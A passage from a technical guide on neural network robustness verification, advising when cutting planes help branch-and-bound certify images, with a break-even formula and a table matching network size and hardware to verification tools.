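3. **Branch for about ten seconds.** Generating and shortening cuts can take longer than that, so they cannot pay off on images that branching settles quickly.
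4. **Compare the distance from zero with what cuts achieve.** On a sample of undecided images, add cuts at the root and note how far the bound rises. CPLEX's cuts raised it by 0.51 on average in the tests by Zhang and colleagues. A rise of that size certifies an image with a bound of −0.4 immediately. At −2.5 it can only help by shrinking the search tree, and at −50 it is probably useless.
5. **Check the break-even point.** Suppose branching without cuts takes T seconds, and cuts take G seconds to find, divide the number of subproblems by s and multiply the time for each by r. Cuts save time if G is less than (1 − r/s)T. With T = 100, s = 3 and r = 1.5, they may take up to 50 seconds to find. If r is larger than s, they never pay.

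If the trial favours cuts, the network's size and the hardware determine where to get them:

| Network | Hardware | Choice |
|---|---|---|
| Up to a few thousand ReLUs | Processor only | Mixed-integer solver with tight l and u, plus single-neuron cuts |
| Up to a few thousand ReLUs | GPU | Solver cuts from the root in GCP-CROWN, together with BICCOS |
| Millions of parameters | GPU | BICCOS and clipping, since the solver may return no cuts in time |
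| Millions of parameters | Processor only | Bound propagation, with cuts only if a trial shows a gain |

If the bound is still far below zero after these steps, using a smaller ε or retraining the network for verifiability will probably certify more images than adding further rounds of cuts.
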